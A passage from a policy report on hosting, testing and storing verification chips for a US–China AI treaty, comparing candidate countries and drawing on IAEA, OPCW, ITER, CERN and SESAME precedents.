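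Saudi Arabia has started with chip design, launching a National Semiconductor Hub in 2024 to attract at least 50 design companies by 2030. It also set up Alat, a state-backed manufacturing company with plans to invest $100 billion in electronics and other industries. In May 2024 Alat's chief executive said the company would give up its Chinese investments if the United States asked it to. American officials had so far asked only for separate supply chains. A verification-chip plant run by a company with that policy would fail the independence condition.

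### What Washington asked in return for AI chips

In late 2024 The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* described American options for selling AI chips to the region, from permissive to restrictive. It warned that too much protection could drive Gulf countries towards America's adversaries. The United States has since chosen to sell large numbers of chips with conditions, many of them about China.

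The pattern began with G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the ruling family. American officials were concerned about its links with Chinese companies, including Huawei. G42 sold its Chinese investments and began removing Chinese equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in the company, under security commitments that the American and Emirati governments had helped negotiate.

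In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a huge AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to the UAE's G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Each could receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, subject to security and reporting requirements. Humain's chief executive had said the company would not buy from Huawei.

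These conditions applied to particular companies, and the Emirati and Saudi phone networks still use Huawei equipment. In 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters because of conditions on the sale, some of which reflected concerns about Huawei. Access to AI chips seems to have influenced its leaders more than access to fighter jets did. This is discouraging for a neutral fab, because the US would still have this leverage after the plant opened. Gulf AI companies need new American accelerators every few years, so a US official who wanted to delay a shipment of verification chips to China could pressure the host country by holding up a much more valuable shipment of accelerators.

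The Gulf states might resist pressure if a treaty gave them a role they valued. They have mediated between enemies, as the UAE did when Russia and Ukraine exchanged prisoners, and they have resources that Austria lacked in the 1980s. But they rely on the United States for their defence. American forces use bases in the UAE, and in November 2025 Saudi Arabia became a major non-NATO ally, which makes it easier to buy American arms.

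### How the three compare on the five conditions

| Condition | India | Malaysia | UAE and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Fairly strong, since neither power can easily direct it | Partial, with some deference to US export policy | Weak, because they rely on US chips and protection |
| Supply | Fails without stockpiles | Fails without stockpiles | Fails without stockpiles |
| Integrity | Weak in China's view, because India has its own reason to spy | Possible, if the plant's ownership satisfies both sides | Possible in a new plant, but with mostly foreign staff |
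| Capability | Weak today, strong from 2028 if Dholera stays on schedule | Good for simple devices, with packaging nearby | None today |
| Durability | Weak, with armed disputes on two borders | Partial | Weak, because of the region's wars |

India's second armed dispute is with Pakistan, which borders Gujarat. The two countries fought for four days in May 2025, and Pakistan used Chinese-made fighter jets. Insurers, suppliers and foreign inspectors might leave Dholera in a longer war, even if nobody attacked the fab.

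The Gulf states are similarly exposed. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar in June 2025, and ships still faced risks around the Strait of Hormuz in late 2026. Chips can travel by air, but a fab needs a steady supply of chemicals, many of which normally come by sea.

Malaysia faces no comparable military threat. It would still be only a partly durable host, because a war over Taiwan or in the South China Sea would disrupt its trade, and a new government could reconsider the trade agreement or the treaty. It could make simple devices at SilTerra almost at once, but a guarantee processor would need a newer process than any Malaysian fab has.

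### Is it better to start from nothing?

Malaysia scores best partly because it has an established chip industry, but a treaty's inspectors might prefer a country without one. A working fab would have hundreds of machines whose software and repairs nobody had supervised for them, staff they had not vetted, and customers with their own secrets. American and Chinese inspectors could monitor a new plant from the start, so neither would have to take its early history on trust. They could watch the foundations being laid, photograph each machine as it arrived, record its software, and seal the rooms that hold masks and keys.

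An attacker could also tamper with a fab during construction. When the United States built a new embassy in Moscow, Soviet workers cast parts of the structure away from the site, without American supervision. In 1985 the Americans stopped work after finding listening devices built into the concrete. They replaced the top floors using their own workers and materials, and the building did not open until 2000. Inspectors at a new fab would have to trace parts back to the factories that made them, and a lithography machine alone has thousands of suppliers.

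A newcomer also has to import the manufacturing process. PSMC's engineers are bringing methods they developed in Taiwan to Dholera, and even inspectors who arrived with the first machine would know little about how those methods were developed. A production line is also least predictable when it starts up, because many chips fail for innocent reasons and engineers constantly change settings. A saboteur could hide tampering among those failures more easily than at SilTerra, where managers have years of records and a sudden change in the failure rate would stand out.

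A new fab may take too long to build to supply the first verification devices. India approved the Dholera fab in February 2024 and expects commercial production more than four years later, even with an experienced Taiwanese partner and a government that pays up to half the cost. A Gulf state starting today would probably not have chips before 2031. A treaty covering fast-moving AI systems would need its first devices sooner, though they could come from another source and production could move later.

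The treaty members could get the advantages of a new building in a country that already makes chips. They could build a small separate fab in Kulim, with both sides' inspectors present from the first day, and hire people who had already run production lines nearby. They could buy used 200-millimetre machines and have both sides examine them before installation. Malaysia would still depend on American tools, and the plant would take a few years to build. In the meantime, SilTerra could make a first batch of simple devices under close observation, if the United States would accept chips from a company with a Chinese part-owner.

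## What do the laboratories of international inspectorates show?

International inspectorates offer good precedents for testing and storing verification chips, but none for mass-producing them. The best example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has its own laboratories, and American, Russian and Chinese laboratories belong to the network that analyses its samples. It leaves seals and cameras in nuclear plants, but relies on governments and private companies to develop and make many of them. It also owns a stock of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which began to arrive 13 years after the stock was first proposed.

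### The laboratories at Seibersdorf

The safeguards laboratories are at Seibersdorf, about 45 kilometres south of Vienna. The Nuclear Material Laboratory checks a country's accounts by measuring uranium and plutonium that inspectors take from declared stocks. The Environmental Sample Laboratory looks for signs of undeclared work. Inspectors wipe surfaces inside a plant with cloths, and the laboratory searches the cloths for tiny particles. In The Fiji Times, the laboratory's head, Stephan Vogt, compared nuclear work to cooking, where something always splatters and nobody can clean all of it up.

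According to the IAEA, samples reach its Nuclear Material Laboratory in anonymous containers with a bar code and a list of tests to run. Other staff later compare the results with what the country declared. An analyst who wanted to protect one country would therefore have trouble knowing which results to falsify, although the material itself may sometimes hint at where it came from.

Inspectors usually take several wipes from the same place, so the IAEA can send them to different laboratories and keep some in case of a dispute. It would need outside laboratories anyway. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* estimated that the agency's own laboratory at Seibersdorf could handle no more than a fifth of the environmental samples, when inspectors were collecting about 600 a year. By 2025 the network had 26 qualified laboratories, run by the European Commission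 and institutions in 13 countries, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency regularly compares the laboratories' measurements in exercises that should reveal a careless or biased laboratory.

A chip treaty could copy most of this. Laboratories in the United States, China and other countries could image chips labelled with codes, without knowing which data centre each chip was meant for or which ones the organisers had altered as a test. The workload would be manageable. If inspectors sampled one in 1,000 of four million chips and sent a tenth of the sample for imaging, the laboratories would image 400 chips.

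However, detailed imaging destroys the chip, so a second laboratory can only examine a different one from the same batch. If a Chinese laboratory reported an alteration that an American one couldn't find, the Chinese laboratory might have received the only altered chip, or it might be lying. The laboratories would have to photograph every layer in front of observers from both sides and share the raw images, so that others could at least repeat the comparison with the design.

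Even a clear laboratory result may not settle a dispute. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had declared no such material. Iran said the particles had come into the country on second-hand centrifuge parts. The agency could not test this properly until 2005, when Pakistan, the source of the parts, let it examine similar ones. The comparison largely supported Iran's explanation. Inspectors who found an odd circuit in a verification chip would similarly need genuine chips from the same production run for comparison. Setting these aside in advance would be much easier than asking for them during a crisis.

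### Staff, money and the last rebuilding

The IAEA office that runs the laboratories has 75 staff, including those who organise shipments and coordinate the network, according to an undated recruitment profile. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* lists a total regular IAEA budget of €442.1 million, which also covers inspections, nuclear safety and technical aid.

Between 2009 and 2015 the IAEA replaced its main safeguards laboratory, which dated from the 1970s, and extended its environmental sample laboratory. Kuno, Claude and colleagues (2016), in *Successful Completion of the Project for Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services*, describe this as the agency's largest capital project up to then. They report that it finished on schedule and slightly under budget, and that sample analysis continued during the two-year move. A new fence and gate also gave the agency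 independent control of security at the site.

The project cost €77.16 million, according to the IAEA, and reduced the time for plutonium analysis from 55 days to 35. Its cost was roughly 1% of the price of VSMC's new chip fab in Singapore. A chip-imaging laboratory would need different equipment, but a treaty's members could probably afford several laboratories on this scale even if they could not afford a fab.

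Eighteen countries voluntarily gave €56.08 million, or 73% of the total. The IAEA depends on such gifts for much of its technical development. In its *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* (2022), the unfunded part of its verification plans came to €69.1 million, up from €45.7 million four years earlier. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the IAEA again asks governments for money, experts and equipment, including help to maintain and expand the laboratory network. A chip laboratory with only two rich members would be more vulnerable to funding cuts than the IAEA, because either one could weaken it by giving less.

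Seibersdorf is a poor model for a fab because it measures samples and makes nothing for countries to install. The whole network handles around a thousand samples a year, and an instrument failure delays results. A fab would have to produce thousands of working chips a day during a production run, all from one tightly controlled process. A laboratory can also correct a mistake by analysing a spare sample, while a mistake in a fab could reach thousands of servers before anyone noticed.

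### What legal immunity prevents

The IAEA's 1957 headquarters agreement with Austria sets out the agency's legal immunities there. Austrian officials cannot enter the headquarters without the Director General's consent. Austria cannot search, requisition or confiscate the agency's property, and nobody can sue the agency in an Austrian court unless it waives its immunity. Goods that the agency imports or exports for official use are exempt from customs duties and trade restrictions. Austria also promises to protect the site and to treat the agency's electricity and water needs as equal to those of essential government services.

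Under terms like these, a minister could not take control of a chip plant's decisions, as the Dutch minister did at Nexperia, and the host could not use its ordinary export laws to hold back a shipment. The treaty would have to say that chips for other countries' data centres count as goods for official use, since that phrase normally suggests office equipment and inspectors' instruments.

Immunity makes spying on an international organisation illegal but does not stop it. In December 2004 The Washington Post reported that the United States had intercepted dozens of phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats. American officials were looking for material that could help them remove him. He won another term the following year.

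A headquarters agreement binds the host country but not suppliers in other countries. In 2025 the United States sanctioned the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court, which has such an agreement with the Netherlands. The sanctioned officials lost access to bank accounts and some American online services, and the court made plans to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product. A fab in Austria or Malaysia with full immunity would be just as vulnerable to losing its American toolmakers, and it could not switch to other suppliers within a few months.

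The host can also obstruct an institution's work without entering the building. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the United Nations in New York. The General Assembly decided that this broke the headquarters agreement, but it had to move its debate to Geneva. A host could similarly upset the balance of oversight at a chip plant by delaying visas for Chinese inspectors, and the plant could not quickly move elsewhere to get around the delay.

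Immunity could protect a saboteur. If someone on the staff altered masks or copied signing keys, the host's police could not enter to investigate without the consent of the organisation's head. The head is supposed to waive immunity when it would obstruct justice, but might hesitate if the investigation would damage the organisation. A treaty could reduce this risk by giving inspectors from both sides a right of entry that the head could not suspend.

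### Who makes the seals and cameras?

The equipment that inspectors leave behind is a closer parallel to a verification chip than anything at Seibersdorf. A seal or camera may spend months in a nuclear plant with no inspector present. The country being inspected must trust that the device collects only what the country has agreed to, and the inspectors must trust that nobody has altered it. Under the verification agreement that *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) describes, the IAEA may use its own cameras or seals only if the parties have agreed to this in a supplementary document.

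The simplest device is a coin-sized metal seal that closes a wire around a container or door. Staff record the unique markings inside each seal before it leaves Vienna and check them against that record when it comes back. The IAEA used about 20,000 of these seals a year when it published *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, and is now replacing them with a type that inspectors can check on the spot. It also had more than 1,400 cameras in use, which it says have tamper-indicating housings and three layers of cryptographic protection.

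The IAEA has no factory for these devices. The European Commission and 23 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, offer it research, equipment and test sites through support programmes. IAEA staff write a proposal for each task, a government decides whether to take it on, and the IAEA and the government each appoint someone to manage it. In the year to June 2025, the American programme delivered a system that measures the enrichment of uranium in sealed cylinders. Germany supplied software for a new handheld detector, and the IAEA hired a contractor to produce the detector.

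This arrangement has let the agency compare rival designs. Nuclear Engineering International reported that it field-tested a French, an American and a German system when it was changing from video to digital cameras. But national laboratories have also given it designs that were meant for something else. An article in Disarmament Diplomacy complained that two of the IAEA's seals were first made for use inside the United States, and that the agency adopted them with very minor changes. A seal for domestic use mostly has to stop thieves and dishonest employees, and the plant's owner shares that aim. In treaty work, the owner is the main suspect and can study the seal for as long as it likes.

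Before the IAEA uses a new seal, specialists must look for ways to defeat it. A seal that fails at this stage can waste years of work. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) recommends that the specialists work with the designers from the start, which costs more and takes longer but finds basic weaknesses while they are still easy to fix. The General Physics Institute in Moscow first suggested this approach in 1998, and an American national laboratory later adopted it. One product was an adhesive seal for the IAEA. Experts from rival countries could presumably attack a draft chip design together too, although each country would be tempted to keep its best discovery secret.

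Such tests do not catch everything. Around 2000, some of the IAEA's new digital cameras failed at sites with high neutron radiation, which disturbed their electronics. Nobody had tested the cameras properly for those conditions. An inspector who found a dead camera could easily have suspected the plant's operator of disabling it.

### Would the two powers accept shared equipment?

The IAEA's record is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of its inspections are in countries without nuclear weapons. In the United States, China and the other three nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it inspects only selected facilities under voluntary agreements, according to its summary for 2024. Neither the United States nor China has had to allow an IAEA camera in a weapons laboratory, which would be more like having a verification chip in a military data centre.

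The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this harder problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted inspectors to be able to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without learning anything about the weapon's design. Their solution was a detector behind an "information barrier", which kept the measurements inside and showed only a green or red light. The host country had to be sure that the detector leaked nothing, and the inspectors had to be sure that the light showed the true result. Russian scientists at Sarov built a working version with American help and demonstrated it in 2009, but no agreement has used it.

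The project shows that scientists from rival powers can build such a device together, but also how long this can take, even for a detector that only had to give a yes-or-no result. A traffic logger is more complicated, and a guarantee processor much more so.

Iran is the best example of what happens when a country stops trusting inspectors' equipment. In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran blamed Israel. The attack destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there and badly damaged another, and Iran removed all four. Iranian officials then suggested that the attackers might have used the cameras to spy on the site. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called this absurd and showed journalists a camera to explain why it could not have happened. In December the agency agreed to let Iranian security experts examine a sample camera and its technical documents,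 and Iran let the agency install new cameras.

Opening a sample camera helped end the dispute, which is encouraging for a treaty that would require chip designs to be published and let each side take chips apart. But the dispute lasted months, during which inspectors could not monitor the workshop, and they never recovered the recordings from the destroyed camera. Iran could also still withdraw its consent, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras after the IAEA's board criticised it. China could unplug a verification chip just as easily, and using a neutral manufacturer would remove one excuse for doing so but would not prevent it.

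### A fuel stock in Kazakhstan

Since 2019, the IAEA has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, one of its member countries. The reserve holds 90 tonnes, enough to fuel a large power reactor, and is stored at a metal plant in the east of the country. If a country loses its normal supply for political reasons and cannot buy fuel elsewhere, it can apply to the agency for uranium, provided that it meets its safeguards obligations. The reserve is meant to give countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs.

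The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposed the bank in September 2006. It offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments raised another $100 million. The United States gave almost $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Some developing countries worried that the bank would become an excuse to deny them enrichment technology. The IAEA's board did not approve it until December 2010, with six members abstaining.

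Kazakhstan volunteered to be the host but did not sign the host agreement until August 2015. Under the agreement, the IAEA kept ownership of the uranium and Kazakhstan was responsible for guarding it. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the agency also made transit agreements with Russia in 2015 and China in 2017. The building opened in August 2017, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019, from France by way of Russia.

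A national scheme was much faster. Russia proposed a fuel reserve in 2007, signed an agreement with the IAEA in March 2010 and had 120 tonnes ready at Angarsk, in Siberia, by the end of that year. Russia already had the uranium and the building, and it remained the owner until the agency asked for a delivery. The parties to a chip treaty might also get a stock sooner by putting existing warehouses in several countries under joint seal than by founding a new institution to own the stock.

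Some of the bank's delays should not apply to chips. Four million small chips would weigh only a few tonnes and could travel by air, so the host would not need its neighbours' railways. The bank also shows that a government with close ties to both Russia and China can host an international stock, and the same government has since joined both the American and the Chinese AI frameworks. No one is known to have tried to seize the fuel, but the bank has hardly been tested, because no country is known to have asked for any. A store of spare verification chips would be in regular use, and both powers would notice every delay.

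The uranium is easier to check in storage than chips would be, because inspectors can measure a cylinder again at any time to find out what is in it. If the seal on a box of chips broke, inspectors could not show that every chip inside was still genuine without destroying the chips, so they would probably have to throw the whole box away. Many small boxes in several places would therefore be safer than a single vault.

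### The 2018 operation in The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has its headquarters in The Hague. In April 2018 it was investigating the nerve-agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. It was also preparing to look into a reported chemical attack in Douma, Syria.

On 10 April four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. Three days later they parked a hired car outside a hotel next to the OPCW. They had an antenna and other equipment in the boot for breaking into the organisation's Wi-Fi network. Dutch military intelligence, working with the British, had been watching them and interrupted the operation. It kept the equipment and put the men on a flight to Moscow the same day. The Dutch government made the case public in October. Russia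 said the men had been on a routine visit.

The officers also had train tickets to Switzerland and had looked up Spiez Laboratory, one of the national laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW. Using a network of laboratories makes a result harder to falsify, since an attacker would have to change the findings of several at once, but it also gives an attacker who only wants to steal information more places to try.

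A chip-testing laboratory would be an even more attractive target. It would hold records of which batches inspectors had sampled, detailed images of the chips, and a list of every weakness its specialists had found, which is what a government needs to cheat. The laboratory should keep that list on computers with no outside connection and fix the weaknesses quickly, because it could not count on keeping them secret for long.

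The episode also involved a dispute over control samples, which are samples of known content used to check laboratories. On 14 April Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Spiez had found traces of BZ, a different chemical agent, in the Salisbury samples, and suggested that the OPCW had hidden this. The OPCW replied that the substance was a chemical used to make BZ, and that its own laboratory had put it in a control sample. A treaty inspectorate that planted altered chips to test its laboratories would risk the same accusation. It could protect itself by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the list of planted chips before testing started and revealing the list afterwards.

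The Dutch and British intelligence services protected the OPCW, while its legal immunities made no difference. A country hosting a treaty chip plant would also need a security service that can catch people like the four officers, but the services that are best at this tend to work closely with the United States or with China. China would not want Dutch intelligence to guard a plant alone, for example. Both powers might have to let the host's service protect the outside of the site and have their own observers watch what that service does inside.

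### Testing, storage or manufacture?

| Function | Closest precedent | What a chip treaty could copy | What would be harder for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and imaging | Seibersdorf and its network | Coded samples, control samples and laboratories in rival countries | Imaging destroys the chip, so nobody can repeat the test on it |
| Holding reference and spare chips | The fuel bank in Kazakhstan | International ownership under a host agreement | Inspectors cannot recheck a whole stock after a broken seal |
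| Approving designs | IAEA seals and cameras | Attacks on the design by experts from several countries | Chips would watch military sites of the two main rivals |
| Manufacture | None | Buying from outside makers | Volume, and a constant need for foreign parts |

Testing is the easiest part of the inspectorates' work to apply to AI verification chips. It needs tens of people and tens of millions of euros, methods already exist for older nodes, and treaty members could start with laboratories they already have. Testing would be useful wherever the chips were made, so members would not have to agree on a neutral host first.

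Holding reference chips comes next. The treaty organisation could take a few hundred chips from each production run, lock them away in several countries under both sides' seals, and use them to settle disputes like the one over Iran's uranium particles. This would need much less space and money than the fuel bank. Storing millions of spares would require more guarding, but the organisation wouldn't need new skills.

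An inspectorate that made its own chips would be doing something new. The IAEA leaves the production of its metal seals to others and concentrates on checking what they deliver, even though seals are far simpler than chips and four million chips would be 200 times its 20,000 seals a year. The obvious way to follow its example would be to buy chips from commercial fabs under close observation, preferably from more than one fab, and to own only the laboratories and the stock of chips.

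## What happens when rival states own a facility together?

Rival states can own a complex facility together for decades, even through a war, but so far they have done so mainly for science. The United States, China and Russia are among the seven members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, and none of them left after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024, which was easier because Russia had never been a member. Iran and Israel both belong to SESAME, an X-ray research centre in Jordan, although sanctions kept Iran from paying the funding it had promised. ITER is the closest model for a jointly owned chip plant, but it has been discouragingly expensive and slow to build.

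| | ITER | CERN | SESAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | China, the EU (through Euratom, its nuclear body), India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, United States | 25 states in 2025, all European except Israel | Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine, Turkey |
| Legal form | International organisation under a 2006 treaty | International organisation under a 1953 convention | Intergovernmental centre founded under UNESCO |
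| Votes | Unanimity on the biggest decisions, otherwise consensus or weighted votes | One per member, with a simple majority for most decisions | One per member |
| Who pays | For construction, the EU 45.46% and the others 9.09% each | Members, roughly in line with national income | Members pay yearly dues; some members and outside donors paid for construction |
| Who supplies parts | Mostly the members | Mostly companies that CERN pays, while research institutes build the detectors | Donors of used equipment, and companies |
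| In a political rupture | Russia stayed | Cooperation with Russia lapsed | Iran stayed but could not pay |

### Paying with parts

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas so hot that atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. Its treaty is the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. Members can pay in cash, but they mostly contribute finished parts, services or staff. Each of the seven members has a domestic agency that orders parts, usually from the member's own companies, and delivers them to the site. The member gets credit for a value that all seven agreed on in advance, whatever the part costs to make.

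Every ITER member wanted to make important parts, to keep the money at home and teach its companies skills for later fusion plants. Six of the seven made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, although fewer factories could have supplied it. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* describes a new factory in the Russian city of Glazov that can make 30 tonnes of superconductor a year. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026) that Russia is supplying 25 systems and that its greatest gain from the project is a superconductor industry of its own.

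Sharing out the work this way made the machine harder to build. South Korea made four of the steel chamber's nine sectors, and Europe made five. The edges of the first sectors did not match the design closely enough for welding. Engineers lowered the first sector into place in May 2022 and had to lift it out for repair in July 2023. ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report* also attributes the project's delays to the pandemic, slow manufacturing of parts that nobody had made before, and faulty cooling pipes.

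The director-general could not simply order a domestic agency to change a part, because the agency answered to its own government and the change might cost the agency money. In 2015, nine years after signing the treaty, the members agreed to a reserve fund to pay for design changes.

When they signed, the members expected to switch the machine on in 2016. The European Commission's *Ex-ante Evaluation* (2025) now puts the end of construction in 2034, the first operation with deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in 2036 and full fusion power in 2039. Assembly has gone better since the latest change of plan. Workers installed the sixth of nine chamber modules in July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported that Europe had delivered its last sector by October.

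Nobody knows what ITER will cost in total, because the members do not pool or fully publish what they spend on parts. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, up by €4.2 billion. If the other members spent in proportion to their shares, the total would be about €57 billion. The true figure is probably lower, since China and India can make many parts more cheaply. Harici still puts the whole project at about €19 billion, less than the auditors' figure for Europe.

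The ITER Organization, the central body, also needs cash. In 2024 it had 1,057 staff and received €386 million in cash contributions and €216 million in kind, according to its *2024 Financial Report* (2025). The cash share was larger probably because work was moving from the members' factories to the site, where the organisation pays for assembly.

### How a member can leave ITER

The United States has already left ITER once. In 1998, during the design stage, Congress refused to keep funding the project. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on with a smaller machine expected to cost about half as much. The United States returned in 2003, the same year China and South Korea joined.

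The 2006 ITER treaty made leaving harder. No member could give notice of withdrawal for the first ten years, and a member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost. The EU, as host, cannot withdraw at all. But a government can stop paying without withdrawing. For 2008, the US Congress approved about $11 million of the $160 million that the administration had requested for ITER.

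Delays have given every member a further veto. The treaty took effect in October 2007 and expires after 35 years, in October 2042. The governments that chose this term in 2006 expected to finish their experiments well before it ended. The last five years are for shutting the machine down, unless France agrees to a shorter period. On the current schedule, ITER would reach full power two years into that shutdown phase. The members can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but they must agree unanimously by October 2036. Russia, the United States or China could therefore block an extension and leave the others little or no time to run the machine at full power.

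New members also need the consent of every existing member. The Pulitzer Center's *United States Blocks Iran from Fusion Megaproject* (2017) reported that American opposition was keeping Iran out of the fusion project, even though the 2015 nuclear deal had encouraged scientific cooperation with Iran.

### Export controls and trade secrets

Under the ITER treaty, no member has to transfer equipment, material or technology if its national export laws forbid it. A government could change those laws, refuse to send a part, and still comply with this clause. The treaty has no compulsory way to settle the resulting dispute. A mediator must hold a meeting within 30 days and finish within another 60, but can only recommend a solution. Arbitration happens only if the parties agree to it.

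If a chip plant's treaty included this clause, the United States and China could still use their export controls to cut off the plant's supplies, which the treaty is supposed to prevent. ITER's members can accept the clause because they all want the machine to work, and a missing part delays everyone.

ITER's rules on intellectual property are a more useful model. A member that invents something while making its parts owns the invention. It must license the invention free to the other members for publicly funded fusion research, and offer them licences for commercial fusion on terms at least as good as it offers anyone else. A supplier's existing trade secrets get stronger protection. The ITER Organization can use them to build, run and repair the machine, but must keep them confidential. The other members have no right to see them, though the supplier's government must try to arrange either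 a paid licence or a supply of the same part.

Toolmakers would probably accept similar terms at a chip plant. But the rival governments' inspectors would have to see some of the kinds of information that ITER keeps from its members, because a secret setting in a machine's software could hide a change to the chips. The American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would be reluctant to show that information to Chinese engineers.

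### Russia's place in ITER after 2022

In 2022 Russia still had to deliver a 200-tonne magnet coil for the top of the reactor. The coil was due to leave St Petersburg in May, but the EU had banned Russian ships from its ports. Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war* reported that it eventually left in November. A senior scientist at Russia's ITER centre said the tokamak would not work without the coil, according to Euronews (2022).

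Russia has since kept its 9.1% share. Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project* describes a disagreement between ITER and the EU's auditors, who had suggested that Russia's role would cause delays and raise costs. In a 2024 interview that Space War carried, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, acknowledged "some difficulties" from the tensions. All seven members remained in June 2026, when the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026) recorded their commitment to keep working together.

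ITER's ties with Russia have even grown in some ways. In 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian state nuclear research centre. In December the institute's head said Russians would take several posts in ITER's management, Sputnik reported. The treaty provides for jobs to be distributed fairly, in line with contributions, and forbids staff to take instructions from any government.

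Critics in Europe object to Russia's continued role in ITER. *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet European Pravda, calls ITER an exception to sanctions and argues that Russia has strengthened its position as a supplier of critical parts. In *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025), a question to the European Commission, the MEP Teodorescu Måwe called Russia's full membership deeply problematic but accepted that excluding one party would endanger the whole project. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied to such questions that a state can leave only by its own choice.

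### CERN's break with Russia

Twelve European governments founded CERN in the early 1950s to rebuild European physics after the Second World War and to share the cost of machines that none of them could easily afford. Its convention forbids work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results. Its largest accelerator runs under the border between its two host states, France and Switzerland. Members mostly pay in cash, so CERN can choose who supplies most of its accelerator parts.

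Russia was an observer at CERN, with no vote. Its institutes worked there under a five-year cooperation agreement that renewed automatically unless either side gave six months' notice. CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. In June its governing council declared that it intended to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus, but kept the option to reconsider (CERN Courier, *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus*, 2022). The council confirmed the decision in December 2023 (CERN, 2023). Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November.

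The break affected about 500 scientists at Russian institutes, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024). Russians who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay. CERN also lost Russian money and expertise, and other countries had to take over work that Russian institutes had promised for the main accelerator's upgrade.

CERN made one large exception, for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow. JINR is an international organisation with several member states, though Russia pays most of its budget. CERN's council kept the agreement with JINR but left in place the restrictions it had adopted in March 2022, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes the exception as a source of hope and controversy.

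The decision suggests that international ownership can protect a facility from measures against its host country. CERN's members treated JINR differently from Russia's national institutes, even though Russia had more influence over JINR than any other member. But they could make this choice freely, because cooperation with JINR gave them physics results and did not require them to install Russian equipment in military buildings.

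### Why CERN could exclude Russia and ITER did not

CERN's members only had to let an agreement lapse to end cooperation with Russia, and Russia had no vote on the matter. The related decision on JINR needed only a simple majority of members present and voting, according to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022). The members could probably have excluded even a full member that broke its obligations, because CERN's convention allows two-thirds of them to do so.

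The ITER treaty has no expulsion clause, and adding one would require every member's consent, including Russia's. General treaty law lets the other parties act together against a state that seriously breaches a treaty, but invading Ukraine did not breach the ITER treaty. Russia kept making and delivering its parts for the reactor.

Those parts gave Europe a practical reason not to look for a way around the treaty. CERN's accelerator was already running when the war began, and other institutes could replace Russian contributions to its upgrade, but ITER was still waiting for a coil that had taken Russia more than eight years to make. Once the coil reached France in early 2023, Russia was less able to delay the project, but it still owed switchgear, power lines and other electrical equipment. The treaty's effect is hard to separate from the effect of this dependence, because both favoured keeping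 Russia in.

### SESAME and the money Iran could not send

SESAME runs a synchrotron, a ring in which circulating electrons give off X-rays for research on materials, medicine and archaeology. The facility, which is modelled on CERN, opened in 2017. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, and Turkey does not recognise Cyprus, yet all five are members of SESAME's council.

Politics has often disrupted SESAME's work. Physics Today's *Progress and problems with Middle East light source* (2007) reported that Iranian scientists could not get visas for a users' meeting in Egypt. Two Iranian physicists involved in the project were assassinated in 2010, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran still stayed in the project, and in March 2012 it joined Israel, Jordan and Turkey in promising $5 million each towards construction. Each pledge was about a seventh of the $36 million that SESAME still needed, according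 to EUbusiness.

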